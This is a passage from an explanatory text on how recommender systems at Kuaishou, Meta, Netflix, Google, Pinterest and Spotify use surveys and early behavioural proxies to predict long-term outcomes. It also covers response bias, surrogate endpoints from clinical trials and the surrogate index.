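When a network learns from behaviour and survey answers together, every example adjusts its weights. With 10,000 views for every answer, the adjustments from behaviour easily overwhelm those from the answers. Li and colleagues designed Kuaishou's system, EASQ, to give the answers their own path through the network.

EASQ adds a small set of extra weights alongside the main ones, using a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer that turns 1,000 inputs into 1,000 outputs has a million weights. LoRA learns a correction to that layer as the product of two thin matrices, which at a width of eight contain only 16,000 weights. A few answers can train 16,000 weights much more easily than a million. Survey answers train the extra weights and a separate satisfaction branch, and behaviour trains the main network. The main network receives the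 output of the extra weights as an additional input, but training it doesn't change those weights.

The satisfaction branch learns from pairs of videos. If s₁ is its score for a video with a favourable answer and s₂ its score for one with an unfavourable answer, the training penalty is

−log[1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))]

The penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the satisfying video's score is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. Training therefore pushes the scores into the right order without requiring them to match a particular rating. This suits a ranking system, which only has to put the videos in order.

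A further penalty passes these preferences on to the main ranker, whose scores alone determine what users see. Li and colleagues adapted it from direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. The penalty falls as the main ranker's scores favour the satisfying video more strongly relative to the satisfaction branch's scores. The original method compares a model with a frozen earlier copy of itself. Kuaishou replaces that copy with the satisfaction branch, which keeps learning, so new answers can influence the main ranker as they arrive.

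Li and colleagues also rebuilt Google's imputation approach on their own system and compared it with EASQ on past questionnaire data. In one part of the app, EASQ put a satisfying video first in 47.7% of cases, and Google's approach did so in 44.6%. In another part, the figures were 51.1% and 44.9%. When the researchers removed EASQ's components one at a time, performance fell most without the LoRA weights.

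They then tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of the main traffic. In the two parts of the app, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and the measure of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by 0.56% and 0.46%. Kuaishou's seven-day measure of retention rose by about 0.04% in both. A seven-day test can't establish sustained value to users, though Li and colleagues take the longer viewing as a sign of it. The survey answers are better evidence that people liked the videos, although EASQ was trained to improve answers to that same question.

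A later Kuaishou system uses the answers differently. Shao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, train only on behaviour and keep the questionnaire as a check. Their starting point is that behavioural signals often contradict each other. For example, a video may rank first among the candidates for its chance of a click and twentieth for expected watch time. The model gives each video an average score and a variance, with a higher variance when the signals disagree. The probability that one video should rank above another is then

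Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where μ is a video's average score, σ² its variance, and Φ the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If the averages differ by 1, the probability is 84% when both variances are 0.5 but only 69% when both are 2. In training, the system gives more weight to the uncertain pairs, because pairs on which every signal agrees are easy to rank and can otherwise dominate.

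Shao and colleagues report that the resulting rankings agree better with questionnaire answers, and that the method improves on earlier Kuaishou systems. Keeping the answers out of training makes them a more independent test. But without them, the model can detect a problem only when behavioural signals disagree, so it will miss cases where people click on, finish and share a video they later regret watching.

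### Asking people whether they will come back

A platform that cares about retention can ask users about it directly. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Meta that asked users, immediately after a recommended video, how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like it. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they separately asked whether a video was worth the user's time and whether it matched the user's interests.

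The team then predicted whether each person would watch videos on the platform the next day. Its basic model used 28 days of past engagement, same-day activity, the user's reaction to the video, and details of the user and the content. The team added each kind of survey answer to this model in turn.

| Information in the model | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 0.830 | 0.630 |
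| Intention to return | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Match with interests | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning, which users answered with one tap, produced a statistically significant improvement over a month of behavioural records alone. The gain was largest for users about whom the platform had the least data.

But the answer may describe the user more than the video. Someone who loves the app will probably say they're likely to return after almost any video, and will then return. This could be why the answers helped most when the model had little history, since the answers would show how attached a new user was to the platform. The comparison doesn't show whether a different video would have changed what the user did the next day.

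Meta found that survey answers about interests did not significantly improve predictions of who would return. Yet it reported higher retention when it ranked Reels partly by predicted interest match. A survey answer can therefore be a poor predictor of who comes back and still help a system choose videos that bring people back.

The figures in the table come from people who answered the survey, but a recommender has to rely on predicted answers for nearly everyone. Bakhshi and colleagues found that intention to return overlapped little with any single engagement signal. This means the question adds new information, but it also suggests that behaviour will be a limited guide to the answers. Combining many signals can help, though it can't recover information that none of them contains.

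For the live system, the team trained a simple model to distinguish "likely" and "very likely" answers from "unlikely" and "very unlikely" ones. It left out neutral answers because they made the model less accurate. The ranker promotes a video when the predicted probability of a positive answer is above 0.76 and demotes it when the probability is below 0.38. Between those values it leaves the ranking alone, which is sensible because the proxy is often wrong. The team chose the thresholds so that the predictions would be correct for 80% of promotions and 60% of demotions.

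In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or about three extra sessions for every 10,000, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 5.6. Complaints changed much more, with reported content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. The system may therefore have been better at avoiding unwelcome videos than at finding ones that brought people back.

Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects", because the results cover only next-day return and a 14-day experiment. They add that a question about one video misses the effect of a whole session or sequence of recommendations. Predicting outcomes months away usually requires other proxies, built from users' behaviour over the first days or weeks.

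### Who answers

All of these systems learn from the small minority of people who respond, and that minority isn't typical. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) found that response rates in a large Google data set were higher where satisfaction was higher. A model trained on those answers will tend to overestimate how satisfied people are. Worse, it may be least accurate for the kinds of people who seldom respond, and so give them poor recommendations.

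The standard correction weights each answer by one divided by the probability of getting it. Suppose the video service shows 10,000 questionnaires to frequent viewers and 10,000 to occasional viewers.

| | Frequent viewers | Occasional viewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly satisfied | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Response rate | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Answers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Satisfied answers | 360 | 50 | 410 |
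| Weight per answer | 25 | 100 | |
| Weighted satisfied answers | 9,000 | 5,000 | 14,000 |

The unweighted share of favourable answers is 82% (410 of 500). Once weighted, those 410 answers represent 14,000 of the 20,000 people asked, which gives the correct figure of 70%. An imputation model can use the same weights in training, so that a mistake about an occasional viewer counts four times as much as a mistake about a frequent one.

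The service knows its response rates for two broad groups, but it has to estimate the probability of a response for each user and item. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues added a second branch to their satisfaction model to make this estimate, and trained it on all the surveys users had seen, answered or not. Only 2% of those surveys had answers, so the team trained on equal numbers of answered and unanswered ones and then calibrated the probabilities, as Google's later system did for satisfaction.

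Weighting makes the results noisier. The 500 weighted answers in the example are only about as informative as 320 equally weighted ones. The noise gets worse when some response probabilities are tiny. An answer with a 0.1% chance of arriving would count as much as 1,000 people, so one careless tap could distort the model. The Google team limited the weights to a range set by the middle half of predicted response rates, which made training more stable but left some of the bias.

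In a live test, the weighted model significantly reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. The reduction was much larger among users with low response rates, as the team had hoped. Unsatisfying engagement rose slightly in the group that responded most often, because the model gives more weight to everyone else, but this increase was small compared with the gains.

A more basic limit is that weighting corrects only for differences the platform can observe. Suppose the occasional viewers' overall response rate is still 1%, but satisfied viewers respond at 1.5% and dissatisfied ones at 0.5%. Of the group's 100 answers, 75 are now favourable, although only half of the group is satisfied. Weighting by group then gives an overall estimate of 82.5% instead of the true 70%. The platform can't detect this error from the answers, because they don't show how satisfied the non-respondents were.

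Statisticians call the required assumption "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who respond are no more or less satisfied than those who don't. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted their answers too, and checked that respondents then closely resembled everyone else in age, region, activity and other recorded features. That check is useful, but it doesn't test the assumption, which is about feelings the platform hasn't recorded. If people respond because they enjoyed a particular video, the assumption is likely to fail.

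Even a randomised experiment doesn't remove the problem. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated an A/B test in which a product change had no effect on satisfaction but raised the response rate from 9% to 15%. Different kinds of people responded in the two groups, so the share of favourable answers appeared to differ by about 7 percentage points. That shift in response was large, but a much smaller one could matter, because the reported gains in Google's and Kuaishou's tests are mostly around 1% or less. Yildiz and colleagues recommend estimating the missing answers separately for each group, using characteristics that explain both satisfaction and willingness to respond. Unequal response rates are a warning sign, but the problem can also occur when the rates are equal, because a change can attract some respondents and put off just as many others.

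## How can early behaviour stand in for outcomes months away?

Platforms observe retention for every user, which is a large advantage over survey answers. But a recommender trained directly on retention would learn very little, and only after a delay.

### Why retention makes a poor reward

Noise is probably a bigger problem than the delay, because a single recommendation barely changes whether anyone stays. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare measuring that effect to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. Suppose 90% of the video service's subscribers renew each month, and a good recommendation raises a user's chance of renewing by 0.01 percentage points. By Chou's sample-size formula, the service would need about 111 million users in each group to detect that effect. It has ten million users in total,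 and it would have to repeat the experiment for every item.

It is also hard to tell how much each recommendation contributed to a long-term outcome. A listener might ignore a podcast in search results, play it when it appears on the home page two weeks later, and still be listening two months after that. The search result, the home page and any later reminders may all have influenced this. The search result may have mattered only because the home page showed the podcast again. In a large company, separate teams run search, the home page and playlists, and each usually tunes its own part for immediate results.

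Netflix's main goal is retention, but it considers retention impractical to optimise alone. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes training a contextual bandit instead on a proxy reward calculated from what a member does with the recommended title. The simplest version gives 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, but optimising it too hard promotes clickbait. A better version also counts whether the member finished the title and gave it a thumbs-up.

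Even these signals can take weeks to arrive. Suppose the reward is 1 point for starting a series, 2 for finishing it and 1 for a thumbs-up. A series that a member started yesterday has only 1 point so far. If Netflix waited for the rest of the feedback, its policy would become outdated and be especially bad at recommending new titles. Pan and colleagues therefore predict the missing feedback from what the member has already done. If the chance of finishing is 0.4 and the chance of a thumbs-up is 0.1, the series gets 1 + 0.8 + 0.1, or 1.9 points, today. A series that the member abandoned after five minutes might get 1.1. The predictions improve as Netflix observes more behaviour.

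Netflix could instead have built a reward directly from the early viewing patterns used to make these predictions. Pan and colleagues prefer to predict the later feedback because engineers can reason more easily about a reward based on finished series and thumbs-ups. Predicting the feedback also lets them correct for biases in who gives it.

Choosing the reward takes trial and error. The team forms a hypothesis about which behaviour reflects lasting satisfaction, writes it into the reward, trains a new policy and runs an A/B test. Often a better model scores higher on the proxy reward in past data, but live measures of long-term satisfaction stay flat or fall. Pan and colleagues attribute this to a reward that is not fully aligned with satisfaction, and they revise it. A team can also learn the reward's weights from data. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024)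 treats the weights on signals such as clicks, shares and viewing time as decisions, chosen to maximise a north star metric such as long-term retention.

### Which behaviours come before more visits?

A company that searches its logs for behaviours that predict later visits will find far too many, because heavy users do more of everything. Someone who opens a video app every day finishes more videos and explores more topics than someone who opens it once a month, and will probably still visit more often five months from now. So finishing videos would predict future visits even if it had no effect on them.

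Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, dealt with this problem at Google by comparing users who started with the same visiting frequency. They examined a broad set of behaviour patterns over time in logs from a platform with billions of users, and kept those that strongly predicted which users would be visiting more often five months later. Maystre and colleagues list the five patterns that were kept: diversity, repeated consumption, high-quality consumption, persistent topics and return visits to particular pages.

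Comparing people who initially visit equally often rules out one explanation for a later difference in visits, but not others. Of two people who each visit ten days a month, one may keep watching gardening videos because she has just bought a house with a garden, and she will visit more often whatever the platform recommends. Xu and colleagues therefore used the five patterns as rewards in a reinforcement learning recommender and tested it in several live experiments, which showed improvements in long-term user experience. These experiments are much stronger evidence than the log analysis, though a gain from using all five patterns together wouldn't establish that each one brings people back.

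Pinterest, where people browse and save images, found that some of Google's patterns did not suit it. Google's system defined high-quality consumption by time spent, but people often come to Pinterest for ideas, so saves and downloads are better signs of their intent. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes Pinterest's search for its own early signals. The team took users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and examined what they did on one particular day. About 4% of these users were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. A random forest trained to identify them reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, which is clearly better than guessing but far from reliable for any one user.

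Simple counts of activity proved misleading. Suppose someone usually clicks on 5 of the 50 Pins she sees, and one day clicks on 12 of 200. Her clicks have more than doubled, but her click rate has fallen from 10% to 6%. When the team compared each user's rate of activity with that user's own recent rate, more clicks per Pin and brief contact with many kinds of content, which had both looked like good signs, predicted less future activity. Saves, long trails through related Pins and deep engagement with varied content still predicted more.

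The team also offers a chain of correlations, which is weaker evidence than Pinterest's live tests. Deeper actions go with longer sessions, and longer sessions go with a faster return. Users whose sessions lasted more than five minutes typically came back about 2.2 hours sooner than the rest. But these two correlations don't establish that deeper actions go with a faster return. If A and B correlate at 0.3, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.82 to 1.

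The team built three kinds of reward for those tests. The table shows their results on the home feed, where each test ran for about a month on 1.5% of traffic. A "successful session" is one with at least one meaningful action, such as a save, a search or a download.

| Reward | What it counts | Successful sessions | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | Downloads and screenshots later in the session | +0.36% | Weekly active users +0.1% |
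| Penalty for shallow views | Pins that a user opens and leaves almost at once, with no useful action afterwards | +0.16% | Total time in the app +0.35% |
| New interests | Engagement with a Pin unlike any of the user's existing interests | +0.10% | Share of weekly users with two or more kinds of use +0.18% |

The first reward adds up later actions and gives less credit to those further from the original Pin. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a download at the next step counts for 1 and a screenshot four steps after that for 0.66. This rule gives the Pin credit for actions that might have happened anyway. Successful sessions are also a weak check on the reward, because a system trained to produce downloads will tend to produce sessions with downloads. The rise in weekly active users is more convincing, because people only have to visit to be counted.

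Pinterest's first attempt at the penalty shows how a proxy can work on average but fail for some people. It treated any Pin that a user opened and left within one second as a bad sign. Home-feed activity improved overall, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement worsening among less regular users. The change also drew activity away from other parts of the app. When the team looked at each type of user separately, they found that the chance of a useful action rose sharply once a view lasted about a second for regular users, and around half a second for the others. The original penalty had counted some worthwhile views by less regular users as failures. With a separate limit for each group, daily and weekly activity trended upwards for both.

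This is a mild case of the same behaviour meaning different things for different people. Pinterest could fix it because the difference varied with a characteristic it had already recorded. The company has since extended downstream rewards to search, related Pins and notifications. Adding the deeper-session reward to notifications raised weekly active users by about 0.11%.

### Predicting a listening habit

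Google and Pinterest reward behaviours that tend to come before a user returns, while Spotify's podcast system predicts the return itself, but only to the show it recommended. Maystre and colleagues hypothesise that recommendations matter in the long run mainly because they help people form habits with particular items, such as a weekly podcast. To avoid the noise from other listening, they predict on how many days the listener will come back to the recommended show, rather than how the recommendation will change everything the listener does on Spotify over two months. In illustrative experiments, this approach reduced the data required by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a generic method.

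For a show the listener has never played, the score is

score = chance of listening if recommended × (1 + expected return days)

Spotify already had a model for the first part, which the team calls "clickiness". The second part contains the new prediction, "stickiness", which is the number of days a user returns in the 60 days after a first listen. Each user already had a list of numbers summarising their tastes. For each show, the team fitted a matching list using data from people who had first played it more than 60 days earlier. Multiplying the user's list by the show's, entry by entry, and adding the results gives the predicted number of return days for that user and show.

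Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would return to it on one day, and a 5% chance of trying a history series and would return to it on six. Counting the day of the first listen, the expected number of listening days is 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 for the interview show and 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 for the history series. A system that ranks shows by this number recommends the history series, whereas one that maximised first listens would recommend the interview show.

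The full method assigns credit by asking what would have happened without the recommendation:

credit = (chance of listening with the recommendation − chance without it) × (listening days if the user listens today − listening days if not)

A devoted fan of a news podcast might have a 60% chance of listening today if Spotify recommends it and a 55% chance if it doesn't. If listening today adds 1.5 days of listening in total, the recommendation adds an expected (0.60 − 0.55) × 1.5 = 0.075 days. This calculation leaves out the listening the fan would have done anyway out of habit.

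For unfamiliar shows, the two terms for what would have happened without the recommendation are close to zero, because a user is unlikely to find one particular show among so many. The team checked this with a holdback group. The system chose shows for these users but never displayed them, and the users were about ten times less likely to discover the chosen show than users who saw the recommendation. Spotify could therefore use the simpler score for unfamiliar shows. The team has analysed familiar shows only with past data, so the live results below don't cover them.

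The method ignores a recommendation's effects on other listening. A new podcast may take time from an old favourite, and an annoying suggestion may make someone close the app. The method also assumes that people who discover a show through a recommendation go on to listen as much as similar people who found it by searching. This assumption, a version of the one behind the surrogate index, held up well in Spotify's first test, where predicted return days closely matched actual ones.

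That test covered 12 markets. Each user received one recommendation for a Spotify original in a banner on the home screen, and the team tracked the results for 60 days. For about 37% of users, all the methods under comparison picked the same show. Among the rest, the long-term method increased the time spent with the recommended show by 81% and the number of days on which people played it by 32%, compared with a method that maximised first listens. Fewer people tried the recommended show under the long-term method. The median listening time also rose by more than 80%, so the increase was not driven by a handful of enthusiasts.

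An 81% gain in time with one show could be a tiny part of anyone's overall listening, so the second test was larger. It ran for nine weeks, with tens of thousands of eligible shows on a shelf near the top of the home screen. In the eighth week, people in the long-term group spent 1.7% more time on podcasts overall. The number of users who made at least one lasting discovery rose by 5.4%, where "lasting" meant listening on three or more days and for at least two hours. Because total podcast time rose, the new habits did not simply replace other podcasts, though they could still have replaced music. The benefits took many weeks to appear in full, so a short test would have understated them.

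### Learning before the 60 days are up

Spotify's method couldn't estimate how sticky a show was until people had known the show for 60 days, so it gave every new release the same default value. Zhang and colleagues designed their "impatient bandit" to use the evidence that arrives during those 60 days. After a week, some of a listener's 60-day total is already known, and that week's behaviour also helps to predict the rest.

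The method begins with a belief about how sticky a new show is likely to be, expressed as an average and a range of uncertainty. It learns this starting belief from older shows, along with how listening on each day relates to listening on every other day and how much individual listeners vary. As new days of data arrive, it updates the belief:

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (early result − expected early result)

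The weight is the covariance between the early result and the final outcome, divided by the total variance of the early result, including noise. An early result therefore gets less weight when it is noisier or less closely related to the final outcome.

This example uses some of Spotify's figures. In the 2023 paper that Zhang and colleagues later extended, listeners returned to the median show on 3.4 of the 59 days after discovery. Half of all shows fell between 2.6 and 4.6 days, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5. The first eight days explained 50% of the variance in stickiness between shows, which implies a correlation of 0.71. The remaining numbers are invented. Suppose people listen to a typical show on 1.2 of the first eight days, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between shows and 1.5 between listeners. A new show's first 14 listeners average 1.6 days.

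The covariance is 0.71 × 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.42. The variance between shows is 0.4² = 0.16, and the noise from having only 14 listeners adds 1.5²/14, which is also 0.16. The weight is therefore 0.42 / 0.32, or about 1.32, and the new estimate is 3.4 + 1.32 × 0.4 = 3.9 days. If the same average came from 1,400 listeners, the noise would nearly vanish, the weight would roughly double, and the estimate would rise to 4.5 days.

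| Evidence about the new show | Estimated return days | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Chance of beating an established show with 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 1.5 | 30% |
| Eight days, 14 listeners | 3.9 | 1.3 | 42% |
| Eight days, 1,400 listeners | 4.5 | 1.1 | 59% |

The uncertainty remains large even with 1,400 listeners, because half of the difference between shows emerges only after the first eight days. Removing that part of the uncertainty requires more days of data rather than more listeners, and by the end of the first month the data explain 95% of the variance.

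The bandit uses a method called Thompson sampling, which experiments more when its estimates are more uncertain. For each recommendation, it draws a random value for every show from that show's current probability distribution and recommends the show with the highest draw. If the two shows in the example were the only ones, it would recommend the new one 30% of the time at first and 59% of the time once the early results from 1,400 listeners were in. The method would act as though there were no delay if early signals were perfect, and would in effect wait the full 60 days if they were worthless.

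Zhang and colleagues compared the impatient bandit with two alternatives in simulations built from real listening records for 200 shows. One waited for complete 60-day results, and the other used a fixed proxy, whether a listener came back to the show the day after discovering it. The fixed proxy did about as well as the impatient bandit for the first month, but then stopped improving because it had settled on shows that were not the best. The waiting method had almost no information to guide its choices for the first 60 days. The impatient bandit did nearly as well as a hypothetical system that could see all 60 days of results immediately.

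In a simulation where a new show replaced an old one every day, the impatient bandit still lost less than half as many listening days as either alternative, relative to always recommending the best show available. Its advantage depended on historical data. When the team replaced the starting belief learned from that data with an uninformative one, the bandit did about as badly as the method that waited for the long-term outcome.

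Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users, with the earlier 60-day system as the control. The two groups saw almost the same number of recommendations for recent releases, but the new method chose shows that led, on average, to over 50% more listening time and over 50% more return days per appearance in the following 60 days. Across all shows on the shelf, old and new, both measures rose by more than 10%. As in the earlier tests, slightly fewer recommendations led to a first listen. Spotify has since introduced the method for all users.

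The live version ranked shows by their current estimates and did not deliberately experiment. Its success therefore supports the way the system updates its estimates, while the evidence for Thompson sampling comes from simulations. The comparison with a fixed day-two proxy was also only simulated, although Spotify's earlier tests had shown that first listens predicted lasting listening poorly.

### Well-being as the delayed outcome

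All of these systems got users to return more often or use the service more, which is what their owners wanted. The results don't show whether users were better off. Maystre and colleagues call their goal long-term satisfaction, but they measure it by listening.

In principle, the video service could use the same Bayesian updating with well-being as the delayed outcome, but it would need past records of both early behaviour and later well-being for the same people. Spotify's simulations drew on 8.77 million listening records, with at least 2,400 for every show, whereas the video service gets 5,000 well-being answers a quarter. If 1% of respondents had watched a particular series, the service would have 50 answers for it, and their average would have a standard error of 0.28 points. That is too imprecise to distinguish a series that raised well-being by 0.05 points from one that lowered it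 by the same amount. People also choose what they watch, so even a precisely measured difference might come from the kind of person who likes the series rather than from watching it.

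## When does a proxy predict the effect of a recommendation?

A proxy can forecast an outcome well and still mispredict the effect of a recommendation. Suppose that in the video service's logs, each extra minute of daily viewing is associated with 0.02 points more well-being. The service then tests a version of autoplay that starts the next episode without a countdown, which adds 10 minutes of viewing a day. The proxy predicts a gain of 0.2 points. But the new autoplay also keeps people up late, and the lost sleep lowers their well-being by 0.5 points, so the net effect is a loss of 0.3 points.

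The prediction fails here even if every extra minute does raise well-being by 0.02 points, because viewing time doesn't capture the lost sleep. It could also fail if people with more free time are happier and also watch more. The extra minutes may then add nothing, in which case the true effect would be a loss of 0.5 points.

### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that a surrogate must both correlate with the true outcome and give a valid test of whether a treatment affects that outcome. If the treatment doesn't change the surrogate, it must also leave the outcome unchanged.

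Prentice turned this definition into two conditions. The surrogate must help to predict the outcome. And once we know a patient's results on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the outcome. With Y for the outcome, S for the surrogate and W for the treatment, the second condition is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Viewing time does not meet this condition for autoplay. Among users who watch for an hour a day, those with the new autoplay sleep less and are 0.5 points worse off than those without it.

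Prentice's own example, breast cancer screening, shows how hard the condition is to meet. Researchers hoped to judge screening programmes by the number of advanced cancers instead of waiting to count deaths. Their definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that the cancers it left out were hardly ever fatal, but narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer faced the same risk of death whether or not they had been screened.

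A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Prentice notes that blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when doctors compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, viewing time might be a fair guide to which of two documentaries a user should see next but not to whether autoplay should be on.

### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

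People with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die of heart disease. The US Food and Drug Administration approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. A later randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, found that the drugs increased deaths. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse.

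*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging this danger. The first is whether the treatment might do harm in a way that bypasses the surrogate, as autoplay does through lost sleep. The second is whether something else, such as free time, might explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated. The third is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on the surrogate.

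The last possibility is especially relevant to personalised systems. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how it could happen at a subscription service. Suppose 80% of the video service's users are loyal and will renew however much they watch. The other 20% are close to cancelling, and each extra minute of daily viewing raises their chance of renewing by 0.2 percentage points. A new feed increases daily viewing by 10 minutes for the loyal users and reduces it by 5 minutes for the others. Average viewing rises by 7 minutes, but the renewal rate falls by 1 percentage point among the users close to cancelling, and so by 0.2 points overall.

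More viewing never made anyone less likely to renew in this example. The average was misleading because it combined two groups for whom a minute of viewing has a different value. If the service can tell which users are close to cancelling, it can value their minutes separately and avoid the mistake. Separate values would not help with autoplay, because they would still leave out the effect on sleep.

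### Agreement between patients and between trials

Prentice's second condition is hard to verify in a single trial. Researchers can check whether the treatment still has a significant effect on the outcome after they adjust for the surrogate, but a non-significant result may only mean that the trial was too small. Some statisticians therefore estimated the share of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) show in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* that this share can exceed 100%, as it did in two large ovarian cancer trials, where it was 134%.

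Their alternative is to collect many trials and measure two kinds of agreement. At the patient level, they ask whether patients who do better on the surrogate also do better on the final outcome, after adjusting for the trial and the treatment. At the trial level, they estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome in each trial, then ask whether the first effect predicts the second. Agreement, measured by R², can be high at one level and low at the other.

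The table also includes two breast cancer examples from *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022). In the ovarian cancer and eye disease examples, most or all of the "trials" are treatment centres within larger trials.

| Disease | Early measure | Final outcome | Agreement between patients | Agreement between trials (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Time until the cancer progresses | Survival time | R² of 0.89 | 0.94 |
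| Macular degeneration | Change in eyesight at 6 months | Change in eyesight at 12 months | R² of 0.48 | 0.69 |
| HER2-positive breast cancer | Time without disease after surgery | Survival time | Correlation of 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Operable breast cancer | No tumour left after initial drug treatment | Time without relapse or other serious event | Event rate 56% lower | 0.03 |

In the last row, patients whose tumours disappeared did far better than the rest. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, how much a treatment increased the number of such patients barely predicted how much it delayed relapse. The estimate is rough because there were only 12 trials, but even the top of its confidence interval is 0.25.

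Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, so the measures correlate across patients even if the treatment affects each one independently. Doctors also react to the early measure. If they give stronger drugs to patients whose tumours remain, those patients may catch up, and a treatment that looked worse at first ends up no worse. A video service would create the same problem if it sent discounts to users whose viewing had dropped. The discounts would keep some of them subscribed, so a change that reduced viewing would seem to hurt retention less.

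A proxy can also become less predictive over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level R² between effects on time to progression and effects on overall survival was 0.98 when few other drugs were available after a first treatment failed. It was 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials from a period with more such drugs.

In a recommender, users correspond to patients and A/B tests to clinical trials. The correlation of about 0.33 between what people write online and their well-being is therefore a correlation across users. Finding out whether a feed that makes people write more cheerfully also makes them happier requires a collection of past A/B tests that measured both their writing and their well-being.

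### The surrogate index

Many organisations have only one short experiment and a large archive of older records. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine them.

| Data set | Treatment | Characteristics (X) | Proxies (S) | Long-term outcome (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short experiment | Known | Known | Known | Missing |
| Historical records | Missing | Known | Known | Known |

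The surrogate index is the expected long-term outcome for someone with particular proxy values and characteristics:

index = E[Y | S, X]

Analysts estimate this relation from the historical records, for example by regression. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and subtract the control group's average from the treated group's average.

The index can combine several proxies, which may correct the autoplay prediction. Suppose the service adds a second proxy, the number of nights a week on which someone watches past 1 a.m. In the historical records, each extra minute of daily viewing is still associated with 0.02 points more well-being, and each late night with 0.25 points less. If autoplay adds 10 minutes a day and two late nights a week, the index predicts 10 × 0.02 − 2 × 0.25 = −0.3, which is the true effect. In a similar example from Athey and colleagues, using clicks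 alone would overrate a clickbait advert, but adding the time people then spend on the seller's website would reduce the error.

The method gives the right answer under three assumptions. Treatment must be random, or at least random among people with the same recorded characteristics. Surrogacy, a version of Prentice's second condition, requires that people with the same proxies and characteristics have the same expected outcome whichever treatment they received. Comparability requires the relation between the proxies and the outcome to be the same in the historical records as in the experiment. The records must also include people with proxy values similar to those in the experiment. If autoplay produced six-hour sessions and the records contained none that long, there would be no data to support the index's predictions for those users.

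A recommender that learns from a predicted long-term reward needs the same assumptions. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) point out that when a system predicts a final outcome by regression on early signals, its reward is a surrogate index and the item it recommends is the "treatment". Surrogacy then has to hold for every item, so two podcasts that produce the same early listening must lead to the same long-term outcome on average.

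### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested their method on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial found that the programme raised average employment in Riverside county by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The team set aside the long-term results for Riverside's 5,445 participants and tried to recover the 6.4-point effect from their early employment, earnings and welfare payments. For historical data, they used records of 13,725 people from three other parts of California.

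The table compares the index with a naive method, which assumes that the average effect so far will apply to all nine years. The estimates are in percentage points.

| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate | Surrogate index | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true effect, seven and a half years early. The naive estimate was almost twice the true effect because the programme's benefits were large at first and then faded. For quarterly earnings, the index estimated a gain of $239 and the naive method $327, compared with $249 in the full trial.

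The researchers also used the data they had set aside to check the assumptions. Among people with the same first-quarter record, programme participants later had employment 5.2 points higher than control participants, so surrogacy failed. Among people with the same six-quarter record, the gap was 0.4 points and not statistically significant. Comparability failed even with six quarters of data, because Riverside's participants later had employment about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same record, a statistically significant difference.

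The index may have worked despite that failure because a constant gap between places makes the predictions for the treated and control groups too high by the same amount, so the error cancels when the groups are compared. If the gap varied with the proxies, some of the error would remain in the estimated effect.

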